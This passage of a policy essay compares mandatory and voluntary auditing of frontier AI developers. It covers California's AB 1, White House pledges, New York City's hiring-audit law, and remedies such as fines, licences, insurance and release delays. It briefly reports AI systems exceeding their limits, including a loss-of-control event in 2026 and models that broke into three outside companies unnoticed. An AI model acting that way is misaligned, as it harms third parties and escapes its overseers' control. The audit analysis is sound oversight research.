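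California's ASSURE Act (AB 1), which Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would have the state assign embedded evaluators to large developers. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient evaluator, as with the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat. They would have to assess models before using them internally as well as before release. They would also have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would extend reporting to the kind of loss of control seen in the summer of 2026.

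*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses AB 1, provided that legislators fix its technical problems, and reports that California's attorney general co-sponsors it. A federal law like the FRONTIER Act could override much of AB 1. California has already begun to regulate auditors. In September, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 starts work on standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

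The White House has chosen to rely on voluntary pledges. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord in September 2026 and later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also promised internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and aimed to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The pledges set no date for the auditors to finish. Anthropic could perhaps meet the hiring deadline with Accenture, and OpenAI with its embedded assessors, so the deadline may produce little new scrutiny at those two companies.

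### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a mandatory audit can fail. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers who screen candidates with certain automated tools must have the tools independently audited for bias every year and publish a summary. The summary compares how often the tool favours candidates of different sexes and races.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 employers (under 5%) and the required notices to candidates from only 13.

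The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others could decide that the law did not apply to theirs. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule a human decision. An employer can say that a manager's judgement counts for more, and a candidate cannot check this. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

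Employers also had little reason to interpret the law strictly. A published table showing that a tool favours men could help a rejected woman sue for discrimination, while penalties under the law start at $500 and rise to $1,500. The law does not set a maximum level of bias or require an employer to stop using a tool that performs badly.

Weak enforcement further reduced the risk of staying silent. The New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, re-examined 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had already checked. The agency had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied largely on complaints but received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising because candidates often don't know that a tool has assessed them.

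Frontier developers are easier to identify than employers that use hiring software, since there are few of them and regulators can check their revenue. But their incentives could be similar. If an adverse finding exposes a developer to lawsuits while a missing or narrow audit carries almost no penalty, lawyers will recommend the narrow audit. Legislators can reduce this risk by setting the audit's scope themselves, requiring reports to go directly to a regulator, and having the regulator check for missing reports without waiting for a complaint.

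### What should follow an adverse finding

People who support audits still disagree about what a bad result should lead to. Northgate's finding was fairly typical, since two missed requests leave the claim about Tern 2's filter unsupported but do not show that Tern 2 is dangerous.

The main advantage of **voluntary pledges** is speed, because companies can agree to methods that legislators would take years to define. But pledges would leave Northgate to decide how to respond to an audit. A careful developer might want the criticism and fix the filter. However, the developer whose audit matters most may be the least willing to act on it, and competitors could gain by ignoring the findings of their own audits.

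Fines have to exceed what a developer gains by launching early. A single $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million a year. A daily penalty, as in the FRONTIER Act, is harder to treat as a business expense because it could reach $365 million in a year. Fines suit clear breaches, such as withholding records, but are a poor response to an honest disagreement over two missed requests.

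**Requiring a court order** protects developers from officials who might misuse a safety law to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge before blocking a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could block the model first and defend the order afterwards. This would be faster in an emergency, and the 45-day limit on provisional orders offers some protection against abuse. But both bills allow blocking only for imminent catastrophic risks, so neither would let the government block a model over Northgate's filter.

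The FRONTIER Act would require licences for auditors (IVOs) but not for models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* argues that IVOs would compete on their track records, and that the threat of losing a licence would keep their work rigorous. It adds that no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. Competition could also reward an IVO for skipping difficult tests, the problem Gujarat had before its reform.

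The licence rules, by contrast, would discourage lenient reports, because an IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequate. It would have a defence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. But this defence might encourage IVOs to list every conceivable weakness, making it hard for readers to find the serious ones.

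**Liability and insurance** could influence developers without a regulator judging each model. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that insurers cannot easily cover frontier AI because they have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk. With such an assessment, an insurer could charge Northgate more until it improved the filter. Freedman heads Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, so he has a stake in this approach.

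Insurance works best for losses that are common enough to price and small enough for the insurer to pay. A catastrophe might bankrupt both the developer and its insurer. The FRONTIER Act would also shield licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except where a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, because one mistake could destroy them. But with this much protection, the main penalty for a careless IVO would be losing its licence.

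**Power to delay a release** is the most direct remedy. Freedman and Hadfield compare AI developers with drug companies, which do not get the final say on whether their trial results justify approval. The FRONTIER Act, which they support, is weaker than drug approval because it does not require an IVO to finish assessing a model before the developer releases it.

A delay caused by a false alarm could keep a useful model from patients or programmers, and an official could delay a model for political reasons. These risks are easier to justify when a release is hard to reverse, as with published weights, or when the developer's own framework forbids the release. If Tern 2 had completed 30 intrusions, an auditor who stopped the sale would only be enforcing Northgate's own rule.

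A law could base the remedy on which claim failed. If the claim about the filter failed, Northgate might have to limit sales to vetted customers until more trials supported it. The committee could vote again after reading the objection it had not been shown. Ordinary findings would then have some effect without each being treated as an emergency, but someone would need the authority to enforce the limits.

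### The charge of false comfort

The case for mandatory audits is strongest where nobody would otherwise find a problem. Freedman and Hadfield point out that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing at the time. The public learned of these incidents because the companies chose to disclose them, and no outside institution could have forced them to.

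Critics share Casper and colleagues' worry that a weak audit may create misplaced trust. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests that measure what assessors intend remain very difficult to build, though it does not oppose audits. People also disagree about the main risks, and it is hard to predict how customers will use a model. If legislators require a certificate before these problems are solved, developers may learn to earn it without becoming safer.

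The Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's misleading accounts, as proof that an auditor's reputation is at stake. But the threat to Andersen's reputation did not prevent the fraud, and investors relied on its audits until Enron failed. A comparable mistake over an AI model might cause harm that no lawsuit could repair.

This criticism applies especially to the Illinois law because a developer could pass an audit by following a weak framework. The law would still give outsiders an independent check on whether the company kept its promises, which they lack in California. Legislators could reduce the risk of false comfort by banning companies from advertising a compliance audit as proof of safety.

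### Would audits entrench the largest developers?

CCIA argues that mandatory audits would impose inflexible costs without making AI safer. The cost of an audit is partly fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Large developers can also spare engineers to answer an auditor's questions, and might book most of the few qualified auditors. Some critics think these advantages are why large companies support regulation.

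The fees themselves are unlikely to have this effect under the current thresholds. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost about $500,000, which is 0.1% of the $500 million in yearly revenue at which Illinois's duty begins. A $5 million audit would cost 1%. Staff time and delays could cost more, but companies below the threshold would avoid those too. Mowshowitz argues that California's new bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage because the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories.

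The concern is more serious for companies just above a threshold and for new audit firms. A developer approaching $500 million in revenue may suddenly have to compete with Google for auditors. A small research group may know more about model behaviour than a large accounting firm but lack the staff to obtain a licence. The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs subcontract specialised work to such groups and would require the government to report annually on barriers to entering the market.

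OpenAI supports the bill, possibly because it sincerely wants audits, prefers one federal law to many state ones, or expects rivals to struggle with the rules. Its motives matter less than who writes the standards and issues the licences. If developers controlled either, they could set requirements that suited their own methods and shut out a competitor with a safer but unfamiliar approach.
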